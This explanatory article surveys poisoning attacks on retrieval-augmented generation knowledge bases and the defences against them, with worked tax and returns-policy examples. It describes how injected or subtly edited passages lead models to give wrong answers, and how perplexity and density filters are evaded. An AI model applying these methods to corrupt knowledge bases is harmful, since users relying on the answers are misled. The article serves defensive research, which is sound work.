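# Sanitisation and Fact-Checking as Defences Against Poisoned Knowledge Bases, and Their Limits Against Small Semantic Edits

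## How a knowledge base is poisoned and where it can be checked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches text relevant to a question from a stored collection of documents, the knowledge base, and gives it to a language model along with the question. The model can then answer from material that is newer or more specialised than its training data, such as a company's internal rules or a hospital's records. Poisoning means adding or altering documents in the knowledge base so that the system gives wrong answers, which an attacker can do without changing the model.

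Operators can defend a knowledge base with sanitisation or external fact-checking. Sanitisation removes, corrects or quarantines suspect documents before the model reads them. External fact-checking tests a document's individual claims against evidence from outside the knowledge base. The methods differ mostly in what they compare a document with: other documents, the model's own knowledge, an outside source, an earlier version of the same document, or nothing. The best-known experiments test these defences against false documents that an attacker has written from scratch. But an attacker can also change one number in a genuine document, and a defence that catches invented documents may miss that change.

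### From the question to the answer

For example, an online shop might have a customer assistant that answers from the staff handbook. A customer asks how long she has to return an unopened kettle. The handbook contains the sentence "Customers may return unopened goods within 30 days."

Before any question arrives, the system splits the handbook into passages, the units it will store, fetch and show to the model. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), for instance, splits the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. A separate model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar subjects have similar embeddings. The system stores each embedding with its passage.

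When the customer's question comes in, the system computes an embedding for it too, and a component called the retriever compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the embedding of the question, p is the embedding of a passage, and a value of 1 means the two point in the same direction. Some systems use the dot product q · p without dividing by the lengths. The retriever takes the k passages with the highest scores (k is 5 in most of the experiments below). The system puts them into one prompt with the question. The model then uses the passages to give its answer, "30 days".

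*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) breaks this path into eight steps and places poisoning at step three, where the system embeds and stores the documents. Every later step can work as designed and the customer will still get a wrong answer.

### Two conditions for a wrong answer

PoisonedRAG was the first well-known demonstration of knowledge base poisoning. Zou posted the first version in February 2024, and the team attacked models from an earlier generation, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4. The numbers are now out of date, but the analysis behind them still holds.

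The attacker picks M target questions Q₁ … Q_M and, for each, a wrong answer Rᵢ. Write D for the knowledge base, G for the set of added passages, and E(Q; D) for the k passages that the retriever fetches from D for the question Q. The attacker wants to make this quantity as large as possible:

(1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, E(Qᵢ; D ∪ G)) = Rᵢ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the share of targeted questions on which the attack succeeds, called the attack success rate (ASR). For an attack to succeed, the retriever must fetch the false passage, since a passage outside the top k has no influence on the answer. The passage must then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

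Zou and colleagues wrote passages with one part for each condition and added five to the knowledge base for each question. They used 100 questions from each of three collections: Natural Questions (Google searches, with 2.7 million Wikipedia passages), HotpotQA (questions that need several passages, with 5.2 million passages) and MS-MARCO (Bing searches, with 8.8 million passages). When PaLM 2 generated the answers and the attacker had no knowledge of the retriever, the attack succeeded for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Without the attack, the same system answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

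They also tested each condition separately, which is more useful for judging defences than the combined result. On Natural Questions, the retriever always fetched passages that met only the retrieval condition, but these produced the attacker's answer for 3% of the questions. It fetched about half of the passages that had only the misleading content, and the attack succeeded for 69% of the questions. On HotpotQA, it fetched 99% of these passages and the attack succeeded every time. A false text that is simply on the subject is therefore often fetched without any special effort to make it retrievable, and a filter that searches for signs of such effort will find none.

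None of the defences the team tested stopped the attack. Rewording the question before retrieval lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, because the false passages were all worded differently. Retrieving 50 passages instead of 5, so that the poisoned ones made up about a tenth of the total, still left an ASR of 41%.

Later attacks use fewer poisoned passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which adds a single passage per question. *One Shot Dominance*, by Chang, Li and colleagues, also reports successful attacks with one poisoned document. A single poisoned passage is harder to notice than five that all support the same false answer.

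### New documents and altered ones

All of these attacks use injected documents, that is, new documents that the attacker adds to the knowledge base. An in-place edit changes a document that is already there. In the notation above, injection turns D into D ∪ G, while an in-place edit takes out one passage p and puts an altered p′ where it was:

D → (D \ {p}) ∪ {p′}

In the shop, an injected document would be a new page headed "Returns policy update" with a limit of 14 days. The handbook still contains the 30-day sentence, so the retriever will probably fetch both, and a check can find the contradiction. An in-place edit changes "30" to "14" in the handbook itself, which removes the true sentence. The altered passage keeps its title, its source and nearly all of its words, so it should score about as high as before for the customer's question and meet the retrieval condition with little extra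 effort from the attacker. In-place edits range from a changed number to a harmless change of wording.

Where an edit can be checked also depends on who the attacker is. Outsiders work through public sources: they edit Wikipedia pages, post false news or set up websites, and wait for the operator to collect the text. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. They mention insiders, who can write to a company's private knowledge base, in a single clause. (Arzanipour and colleagues use "insider" differently, to mean someone with access to the model's internals.) An outsider who edits a public page also makes an in-place edit, but the operator can catch it when collecting the new version. An insider may change the stored copy after every import check has run.

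### Three places for a check

A check on entry runs when a document arrives or changes. The operator then has the whole document, its origin, the rest of the knowledge base and, if someone kept it, the previous version. No user is waiting, so the check can be slow. But nobody knows yet which of the document's statements users will ask about, so a thorough check has to cover them all, and the work grows with the size of the collection. Zou and colleagues reworded questions but not the stored passages because running a language model over millions of passages would have taken too much computation. An entry check also protects the knowledge base only if every write passes through it.

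After retrieval, the question is known and only a handful of passages remain, so a check can compare them with one another. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter called FilterRAG at this point. The retriever fetches more passages than the answering model needs. A smaller language model drafts an answer from each one, and the filter discards passages in which the words of the question and of that draft answer are unusually dense. For every question, the small model must run once per fetched passage while the user waits. The check covers only fetched passages, so it cannot use a true version that ranked too low to be retrieved.

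Last, a check can run on the draft answer before it reaches the user. The check can use both the draft and the passages, and it has less to verify because the draft usually contains fewer claims than the passages. The system can compare the draft with the answer the model gives without any passages, or look for outside evidence. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead looks for signs of poisoning in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing the text. Edemacu and colleagues point out that this requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that sell models do not give. The delay is longest at this stage, because the system has already generated an answer that it may have to discard. The false document also stays in the knowledge base for the next customer, unless someone traces the error back to it.

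### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose the shop's knowledge base holds 1,000 passages. An attacker has poisoned 10 of them, one for each of 10 questions, and the assistant now gives the attacker's answer to 9 of those questions, so the ASR is 90%. The shop then runs a filter that flags 28 passages, 8 poisoned and 20 clean.

- Recall is the share of poisoned passages that the filter catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
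- Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are poisoned: 8 of 28, or 29%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean passages that the filter wrongly flags: 20 of 990, or 2%.

If the shop deletes everything flagged and the two remaining poisoned passages both work, the ASR falls to 20%.

A false positive rate of 2% sounds harmless, and in a small handbook it may be. In the Natural Questions collection it would mean about 53,600 clean passages flagged. The PoisonedRAG experiment added 500 poisoned ones, so even a filter that caught all 500 would have a precision below 1%, and someone would have to go through the rest by hand or lose them. (Zou and colleagues also report precision and recall, but theirs measure how many poisoned passages the retriever fetched and have nothing to do with a filter.)

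The attack success rate (ASR) can be low even when a system answers badly. A system that has lost its good passages may give no answer, or a wrong answer other than the attacker's, and neither counts as a successful attack. Evaluations should therefore report the share of correct answers alongside the ASR.

### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) report both figures in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They ran 13 attacks against 7 defences on 15 question sets. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a particular wrong answer. The other six are denial-of-service attacks, meant to make the system reply "I don't know", three of them only when the question contains a chosen trigger phrase. Five of the question sets are standard ones, including the three that Zou's team used, and the other ten are enlarged versions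 of those five. For each class of attack, the team drew 100 questions from each standard set, keeping only questions for which the clean system did not already give the attacker's answer. The default system fetched five passages by cosine similarity and answered with GPT-4o-mini.

PoisonedRAG was less successful here than in its original evaluation. Its variant without knowledge of the retriever had an attack success rate of 62% on Natural Questions, and between 54% and 85% with different models writing the false passages and answering the questions. The table lists this attack alongside JamOracle, a denial-of-service attack, on the same question set. Without any attack, the system correctly answered 82% of the questions used for PoisonedRAG.

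| Defence | What it does | PoisonedRAG: ASR | PoisonedRAG: correct answers | JamOracle: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 27% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before retrieval | 62% | 25% | 97% |
| InstructRAG | Has the model judge the passages and explain its answer | 57% | 39% | 0% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately, then combines the answers | 31% | 43% | 11% |
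| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with what the model already knows | 58% | 39% | 1% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes text that a language model finds surprising | 60% | 27% | 88% |
| Norm filter | Removes passages with unusually large embeddings | 61% | 27% | 87% |
| TrustRAG | Clusters the fetched passages, removes suspects, adds the model's own knowledge | 5% | 68% | 1% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG almost eliminate the denial-of-service attack but barely reduce the false-answer attack. A likely reason is that a model can recognise a refusal as unhelpful and fall back on what it learned in training, whereas a plausible false statement looks like other evidence. The two filters that score passages one at a time have almost no effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the knowledge base, whose texts vary so much in source and style that no single threshold separates the poisoned from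 the clean.

TrustRAG stops the wrong-answer attacks, but it does so by discarding good evidence along with the bad. The problem appears in the benchmark's enlarged sets, which add 5 or 30 passages per question that support the correct answer. On the version of Natural Questions with 5 extra passages, TrustRAG wrongly flagged between 78% and 98% of the clean passages, depending on which of the seven wrong-answer attacks was used. According to its logs, it often discarded every retrieved passage, even when all of them were clean. Without an attack, the system answered 98% of these questions correctly; under attack with TrustRAG, it answered around 70% correctly. For four of the seven attacks, the defended system gave fewer correct answers than the undefended one. These results, together with the failure of the other six defences to stop much of the wrong-answer attack, are the main basis for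 the benchmark's verdict that current defences are not robust.

Some measures outside the list of seven helped more. The extra correct passages alone cut PoisonedRAG's ASR from 62% to 11%, and using 30 of them cut it to 3%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the team knew which questions the attacker would target and wrote the passages to rank high for them. FLARE, which has the model fetch passages only when it is unsure of its own answer, also cut the ASR to 11%, though it can only work where the model already knows the subject. The similarity measure mattered too, as the Phantom attack succeeded for 97% of the questions under the dot product but for none of them under cosine similarity.

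The ten answering models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already did against some attacks, though PoisonedRAG still had an attack success rate of 56% against it. The larger gap is that every attack in the benchmark adds text rather than editing a passage in place. This may matter because, for most of the original Natural Questions queries in the benchmark, only one of the five fetched passages supported the correct answer. Injected text has to outweigh that passage, but an attacker who edits it leaves the model with no correct passage to read.

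## What a fine-grained semantic edit is

A fine-grained semantic edit is an in-place edit that changes a few words of a text but keeps it fluent and on the same subject. It may or may not change what the text claims, which matters because fact-checkers look for false claims. Researchers often describe such edits as preserving meaning, but they use the phrase in two senses.

### Two senses of "preserving meaning"

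In the looser sense, an edit preserves meaning if the text stays on the same subject and reads much as it did before. Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) use the phrase roughly this way in *When Claims Evolve*. They tested whether software that matches online claims with published fact-checks still finds the right article after users reword a claim. One rewording inserts a "not" into the sentence "Covid-19 is only as deadly as the seasonal flu". Another turns a Harvard study into an Oxford one. Each counts as a valid version of the original claim because the same fact-check still applies. That is sensible for finding the article, but the Covid-19 sentences with and without "not" cannot both be true.

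In the stricter sense, an edit preserves meaning only if every statement keeps its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. "The deduction is $15,000" and "the deduction is $15,500" are on the same subject and read alike, but are true in different circumstances. From here on, "meaning-preserving edit" has this stricter sense. A fact-changing edit is one that makes a true statement false.

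### Entailment in both directions

The stricter sense can be defined exactly in terms of entailment. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines a text T as entailing a text H if a person who reads and trusts T would infer that H is most likely true. In one of its examples, a sentence about when to give the drugs that slow down Alzheimer's disease entails that drugs can slow the disease. In another, a sentence in which a health official stresses that something is not a confirmed case of rabies does not entail "A case of rabies was confirmed", although the two sentences share nearly all their important words.

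The survey also gives the definition in logic:

(φ_T ∧ B) ⊨ φ_H

Here φ_T and φ_H are the two texts written as logical formulas, and B is the background knowledge that readers share. The symbol ⊨ means that the right side must be true whenever everything on the left is true. "Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa" entails "Mona Lisa is the work of Leonardo da Vinci" if B contains the rule that whatever someone paints is that person's work. With only this rule in B, the second sentence does not entail the first, because people also produce works by composing or sculpting.

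An edit that turns a passage p into p′ preserves meaning in the strict sense if the entailment holds in both directions (p and p′ stand here for the formulas of the two passages):

(p ∧ B) ⊨ p′ and (p′ ∧ B) ⊨ p

If only the first half holds, p′ contains part of the information in p and adds nothing. *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) describes this relation as a subset.

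People are more lenient when they judge paraphrases by eye. In the annotated corpus of *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), only 64% of the sentence pairs marked as paraphrases entailed each other. In another 28%, only one sentence entailed the other, and in 8% neither did. One pair in the last group equated getting something with having a higher chance of getting it. None of the pairs were contradictions, so the annotators accepted paraphrases that lost information but none that reversed the meaning. *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation* (2022) points out that automatically collected paraphrase resources do not meet the strict definition either. A model trained on them to recognise paraphrases may therefore accept an edit that removes an important condition.

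### One passage, five edits

In the United States, the standard deduction is a fixed amount that taxpayers can subtract from their income before they work out their tax. Those who itemise list their actual deductible expenses instead. In October 2024 the IRS (2024), the American tax authority, announced a standard deduction of $15,000 for single people for the 2025 tax year. A tax-advice service might have stored this passage at the time:

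> For tax year 2025, the standard deduction for single filers is $15,000. The IRS adjusts the amount for inflation each year. Filers who itemise their deductions cannot take the standard deduction.

All three sentences were true that month. Suppose that an attacker edits the passage and a fact-checker examines the result on the same day.

The mildest edit replaces words with synonyms:

> For tax year 2025, the standard deduction for single taxpayers is $15,000. The IRS adjusts the amount for inflation every year. Taxpayers who itemise their deductions cannot claim the standard deduction.

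The edit changes four words but none of the claims. Each version entails the other, given that "filers" and "taxpayers" are the same people here. No sentence is false, so a fact-checker has no error to find. An attacker might still make the edit to move the passage up or down the ranking for some question. Some near-synonyms would change a claim, though. If "unmarried" replaced "single", the first sentence would no longer be true of all the filers it describes. American tax law has a separate category, head of household, mostly for unmarried people who support a relative, and their deduction was $22,500.

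Changing the number is simpler. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) uses this same deduction as an example and changes $15,000 to $15,500. The rest of the passage stays the same, but the first sentence is now false. A filer in the 22% tax bracket who relied on it would pay $110 too little. A fact-checker can test this specific claim against an official figure.

Changing a name or a negation also gives the fact-checker a false claim to find. If the attacker replaces "IRS" with "Social Security Administration", the second sentence becomes false, though few readers would lose money over it. Changing "cannot" to "can" in the third sentence does more damage, because a filer might then subtract both the standard deduction and the itemised expenses.

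Honest writers make the same kinds of errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classified 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. It found 121 word errors, such as the wrong American state or "employment" for "unemployment", and 79 errors in numbers, dates or units. A false figure in a knowledge base is therefore weak evidence of an attack, even when a fact-checker is right to flag it.

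The fourth edit replaces a name with a vaguer phrase, so that the last sentence becomes "Filers who itemise their deductions cannot take that benefit." Most people will take "that benefit" to mean the standard deduction, in which case no claim has changed. Software that links mentions of the same thing may miss the connection and record the benefit as something separate. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses vague references of this kind, as well as fact-changing edits, against systems that build a network of entities from their documents. A fact-checker who reads the whole passage will find nothing false, but one who receives only the last sentence may not know which benefit to look up.

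The blurred version also shows why the definition depends on how people read a text. Someone could take "that benefit" to mean the yearly inflation adjustment, a different claim. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis discuss the same difficulty with the sentence "A bomb exploded near the French bank", which entails that a bomb exploded near a building only if the bank is a financial one. They suggest either judging a text in its context or accepting any possible reading. Judging in context is safer for a knowledge base, because accepting any possible reading would allow an edit that most readers misunderstand.

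In the fifth edit, the attacker deletes the last sentence:

> For tax year 2025, the standard deduction for single filers is $15,000. The IRS adjusts the amount for inflation each year.

Both remaining sentences are true, so a fact-checker who tests them one by one will find each supported. But a single filer who asks whether she can take the $15,000 on top of her itemised expenses may now get the wrong answer, because the passage no longer contains the rule against it. The original entails the shortened version, but not vice versa. The edit is therefore neither meaning-preserving nor fact-changing. Someone who has the earlier version can see at once that a condition is missing.

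Some deletions make a true sentence false. Without the word "single", the first sentence would give $15,000 as the deduction for filers in general, which is false for married couples filing jointly, who could deduct $30,000. Deleting the entire last sentence would not create a false claim.

| Edit | What changed | What stayed | Entailment | Any false sentence? | Anything for a fact-checker to find? |
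|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Four words | All three claims | Both directions | No | No |
| Changed number | $15,000 became $15,500 | The subject and the other two claims | Neither direction | Yes, the first | Yes, the amount |
| Changed name or negation | "IRS" became "Social Security Administration", or "cannot" became "can" | The subject and the other two claims | Neither direction | Yes, the second or the third | Yes, the agency or the rule |
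| Blurred name | "The standard deduction" became "that benefit" | All three claims, on the intended reading | Both directions, on the intended reading | No | No, though the sentence may be hard to check alone |
| Dropped qualification | The last sentence is gone | The first two claims | From the original to the edited version only | No | No false claim, only an omission |

### Typos, hidden text, instructions and invented documents

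A misspelling such as "deducton" changes the form of a word, but readers can still recover the claim. Magomere and colleagues therefore list typos and capitalisation changes separately from negation and replaced names. Iwamoto and colleagues similarly distinguish proofreading, which deals with grammar, from revising, which deals with facts. But a typing error can also change a fact. One of the Nikkei corrections replaced "two tons" with "20 thousand tons". Accidentally dropping a zero from $15,000 is still a fact-changing edit, and a spelling checker will accept it.

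Hidden text is text that a program extracts from a file but a human reader cannot see, such as white letters on a white page. The visible document may be correct. An operator can look for hidden text by comparing the extracted text with the page on screen. This comparison cannot reveal a fine-grained semantic edit, because the edit appears identically in both.

Some attackers embed instructions to the language model in a document. An instruction is neither true nor false, so the entailment test does not apply to it. A filter can look for text that addresses a model, which would be out of place in a tax guide. All five edited versions of the tax passage, however, contain only ordinary statements about tax.

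A wholly fabricated document has no earlier version, so there is no original meaning for an edit to preserve. Changing individual words does not by itself make an attack fine-grained. In *RefineRAG*, for example, Wang, Wang and Wang (2026) replace single words, but they do so in false passages that they have written themselves and then inject.

### Hard cases

Suppose an edit changes "is $15,000" to "is up to $15,000" or "is about $15,000". The two versions differ in meaning, since a deduction of $5,450 fits only "up to" and one of $15,200 fits only "about". An exact $15,000 fits both, so on a literal reading the original entails each edited version, but neither entails the original. Like dropping the sentence, either edit loses information without creating a false claim.

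Many readers, however, will infer from "up to" that some single filers get less than $15,000. The IRS's *Topic no. 501, Should I itemize?* suggests that they are wrong, since it describes the deduction as a flat amount for each filing status. But the IRS's *Topic no. 551, Standard deduction* lists exceptions. For 2025, the deduction for someone who can be claimed as a dependent is limited to $1,350 or earned income plus $450, whichever is greater. A student who earned $5,000 would therefore get $5,450. An unmarried person aged 65 or over gets an additional $2,000, which takes the total above $15,000. Two careful fact-checkers could therefore reach different verdicts on "up to $15,000", depending on whether they apply it to the basic amount or the total. The original sentence has the same weakness, since it ignores both groups.

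A stored passage can also become false without being edited. The IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions* explains that a law of 4 July 2025 raised the deduction for single filers to $15,750 for the 2025 tax year, which made the stored figure of $15,000 false that day. If the operator then corrects it to $15,750, the correction fails the test of two-way entailment, just as the attacker's $15,500 did. The test shows only whether two versions mean the same thing. To decide which one is true, a checker also needs a date and the facts as they stood on that date.

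An attacker can replace a current value with an outdated one. The US standard deduction for single filers is $16,100 for 2026, according to the IRS (2025), and Sweet (2026), in *IRS raises 2027 standard deduction and child tax credit*, reports $16,600 for 2027. Giving $15,000 as the current amount in 2026 is false, but the figure comes from a real IRS announcement that is still online, marked as historical. Patil treats correct values from an earlier tax year as a separate class of manipulation. The mistake is also easy to make by accident. Patil's April 2026 paper uses $15,000 as the correct figure in its example, nine months after the law changed it.

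A sentence that gives the year with the amount, such as "For tax year 2024, the deduction was $14,600," usually stays true when the amount later changes. Without the year, it becomes false at that point. Deleting "For tax year 2024" is therefore a small edit that may do no harm until later. The date did not protect the 2025 figure, because the law changed that amount after the year had begun.

Rounding is harder to classify. "About $16,000" is a true description of $15,750, though it contains less information. "$16,000" without "about" may be acceptable in conversation, but on a tax return it is wrong by $250. The wording does not always show whether a number is rounded, since $15,000 looks like an approximation and was the exact legal amount. Anyone who applies the definition to numbers therefore has to choose a tolerance ε and treat two values v and v′ as the same if

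|v′ − v| ≤ ε

Whether a small edit is harmless or changes a fact depends on the question being asked. A tolerance of $250 might do for a rough household budget, but a tax return needs a tolerance below one dollar, and Patil's threat model includes insiders who change a number by only 1. An operator who checks documents on entry does not yet know the question, so they have to use the strictest tolerance that any user might need.

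## Filters that read each document on its own

The least resource-intensive way to clean a knowledge base is to judge each document by itself, without comparing it to another document, an outside source or an earlier version. Some filters score only the form of the text, such as its fluency or grammar. Others ask a language model whether anything in the text looks wrong. Most of these checks can run as soon as a document arrives, before anyone asks a question.

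### Perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives a probability to each next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Perplexity measures how far the text departs from the model's predictions:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens, and P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gives token i based on the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the last four tokens of the shop's sentence about returns, "within", "30", "days" and the full stop, probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity of these four tokens is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter removes documents whose perplexity is above a threshold.

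A perplexity filter works against attacks that pick tokens one by one to move a passage closer to a question, because the resulting text is often gibberish. *MIRAGE* (2025) reports a median log-perplexity of nearly 5 for one such attack, against about 1 for ordinary documents. But MIRAGE's own poisoned documents are fluent and also scored about 1, so the filter could not tell them from clean ones.

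Changing "30" to "14" barely raises the perplexity. If the model gives "14" a probability of 1/16, a quarter of what it gave "30", and its other predictions stay the same, the perplexity of a 100-token passage is multiplied by the hundredth root of 4, or about 1.014. A score of 30 becomes 30.4. A replacement 1,000 times less likely than the original would raise it only to about 32.

Perplexity varies widely among clean passages. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured 495 clean passages from Natural Questions and found a mean perplexity of 29.0 with a standard deviation of 101.1. The 275 poisoned passages from its own attack averaged 12.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1. They were more predictable than the average clean passage, so a filter for high perplexity would let them through. Removing text with unusually low perplexity instead would have discarded the most reliable passages in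 a collection of financial documents.

An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence, can also lower a document's perplexity to evade it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) found an average perplexity of 46.6 for 100 clean financial documents and 154.1 for 100 malicious ones, but the attack could be adjusted until its documents had lower perplexity than the clean ones. *Joint-GCG* (2025) also found raised perplexity in its poisoned texts, then kept the attack within the normal range and concluded that a simple threshold was inadequate.

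Two refinements look for unevenness within a passage. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) splits each text in two and compares the perplexity of the halves, since joining a garbled string to a fluent false statement gives one half a much higher perplexity than the other. It also checks the higher of the two perplexities, which can catch a text that is garbled throughout. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) hides a passage's key words, uses a language model to estimate how probable each one is in its place, and removes passages whose key words are abnormally improbable.

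The word-by-word method avoids the averaging that hides a small edit in a long passage, but it still depends on the new word being an unlikely choice. In "within __ days", both 14 and 30 are plausible limits for a shop.

### Repetition, grammar, overlap and hidden text

Other filters count features of the text directly. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) uses a cheap substitute for perplexity that needs no language model:

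p(d) = min[ 1, 0.6 (1 − ω) + 2.0 · max(0, ε − 0.12) ]

Here ω is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and ε is the share of the text taken up by its most frequent word. A document that repeats a few keywords gets a high suspicion score. The tax passage from the previous section has 31 words, 22 of them different, and "the" occurs four times. That gives ω = 0.71, ε = 0.13 and a score of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes $15,000 to $15,500, or "cannot" to "can", the score stays the same because none of the counts change.

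A grammar checker can catch badly assembled text, but not a grammatical sentence that states the wrong amount. Measuring overlap with the question is more useful against attackers who copy a target question into their passage so that the retriever fetches it. One measure, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest series of question words that appear in the passage in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the question. For "How long do I have to return an unopened kettle?" and the handbook sentence, the series is "return unopened", so the score is 2/10, or 0.2. A passage that contains the entire question scores 1, even if it is an honest page of frequently asked questions. Changing the time limit in the handbook sentence does not change its score.

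A hidden-text filter deletes characters that would not show on the page, including any concealed instructions to the model. It does not change visible sentences, whether they are true or false.

### RefineRAG's scores

RefineRAG, which Wang and colleagues published in April 2026, is an attack designed to look natural on these measures. Each word it swaps into a false passage must fit the sentence and bring the passage closer to the question. As in the PoisonedRAG experiments, the attacker adds five passages for each of 100 questions. The table gives the results for Natural Questions, with Llama-2-7B generating answers and GPT-2 measuring perplexity.

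| Attack | ASR | Perplexity | Grammar errors per text | Repetition | Overlap with question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no access to the retriever | 54% | 55 | 2.21 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| PoisonedRAG, with access to the retriever | 59% | 373 | 6.54 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Instructions to the model | 80% | 107 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meaningless strings | 0% | 8,210 | 9.11 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| RefineRAG | 90% | 118 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

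Repetition here means similarity among the texts that one attack produces, so an operator would need several of them to notice it.

RefineRAG has the fewest grammar errors. Wang and colleagues say it also has the lowest repetition, although one version of PoisonedRAG scores 0.00 in their table. But RefineRAG's perplexity of 118 is more than twice that of the PoisonedRAG version that works without access to the retriever, so a threshold low enough to remove a typical passage from that version would also remove a typical RefineRAG passage.

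Wang and colleagues conclude that RefineRAG bypasses fluency filters, but they did not run one. They scored the poisoned texts without setting a threshold, and they give no scores for clean passages from the same collection. The claim may well be right, because clean text varies widely, but the experiment does not establish it. They leave external fact-checking to future work.

The RefineRAG attack also works on newer models, with a success rate of 81% against Qwen3-Max. But the word swaps contribute little to its success. Without them, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time on Natural Questions with Llama-2-7B, because the passages were already false and on topic. The swaps mainly made the retriever return the passages more often. RefineRAG is therefore better evidence about fluent invented documents than about small edits to genuine ones.

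### FilterRAG's word density

FilterRAG, the filter that runs after retrieval, scores each fetched passage d by how densely it contains the words of the question and of the small model's draft answer. Edemacu and colleagues define the score as:

Freq-Density = Σ Freq(w, d) / UniqueWords(d)

The sum runs over the words w in the passage that match a word in the question or the draft answer, and Freq(w, d) is how often each occurs. Words match if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is high enough (0.6 by default), so a synonym can count. The filter discards passages that score 0.2 or more. The idea is that an attacker has to fit the words of the question and the false answer into a short text, while an honest passage usually covers other things too.

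With GPT-4 answering, FilterRAG cut PoisonedRAG's attack success rate from 87% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 90% to 9% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 9% on MS-MARCO. The system answered 82%, 87% and 84% of the questions correctly, compared with 83%, 91% and 85% without poisoning. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, feeds the density score and three other measurements, including perplexity, to a trained classifier. It usually kept more of the correct answers than FilterRAG.

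The filter's threshold strongly affects both attack success and accuracy. On MS-MARCO, lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduced the ASR from 9% to 5%, but correct answers fell from 84% to 62% because the filter removed clean passages. Raising it to 0.5 increased the ASR to 54%. In their conclusion, Edemacu and colleagues report an accuracy loss of no more than 0.2%, but FilterRAG reduced accuracy on HotpotQA by 13 percentage points when LLaMA-3 was the answering model.

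The test was also easy in some respects. The filter always received two poisoned passages and two clean ones, and the answering model needed only two passages. In a real knowledge base, nearly all fetched passages would be clean, so the filter would have more chances to raise false alarms. The experiment included only one attack, PoisonedRAG.

FilterRAG is particularly weak against in-place edits because the draft answer comes from the passage under inspection. Suppose the handbook passage has 70 different words, four of which ("return", "unopened", "30" and "days") match the question or the draft answer. Its density is 4/70, or about 0.06, and it passes. After the edit, the small model drafts "14 days" instead of "30 days", so "14" replaces "30" among the matching words and the density is still 4/70.

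### A few changed words in existing documents

Wen and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on edits to existing text. They attacked GraphRAG, a form of RAG that turns documents into a network of entities and relations and answers questions using summaries of parts of that network. A false relation or broken link in the network can affect many answers. The team made two kinds of edit, only one of which was meant to add false statements to the text.

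The targeted edits alter facts or tone in a few passages so that the system gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. GPT-4o rewrote the passages. The attack succeeded for 93.1% of questions about *The Little Prince*, 89.5% of those about Wikipedia's article on the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and 91.2% of those about its article on the Japanese asset price bubble.

The most quoted figure for the size of these edits, 48 words out of 94,496, is the minimum for *The Little Prince*. The average was 155 words in that book and over 300 in each Wikipedia article. The total of 94,496 also looks doubtful, because *The Little Prince* has roughly 17,000 words in English. It may be a count of characters, in which case the smallest attack changed about 0.3% of the book rather than 0.05%.

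The universal edits are meant to lower accuracy on all questions while keeping the local meaning of each passage. They make pronouns and other references less clear, like "that benefit" in the tax example. Changing 60 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War lowered the accuracy of Microsoft's GraphRAG from 95% to 50%, and that of a second system, LightRAG, from 90% to 45%. Ordinary synonym swaps lowered both only to 85%.

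Wen and colleagues told the rewriting model to preserve local meaning but did not check for entailment in both directions, so some edits may have changed a claim. Where the instruction worked, the answers got worse even though every sentence was still true. An ordinary RAG system, which shows the model whole passages instead of a network, might be less affected, but the study did not include one.

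Detectors found very few edits of either kind. Wen and colleagues report precision and recall, along with the F1 score that combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for a perfect detector and close to 0 if either precision or recall is close to 0.

| Edits | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Perplexity filter | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
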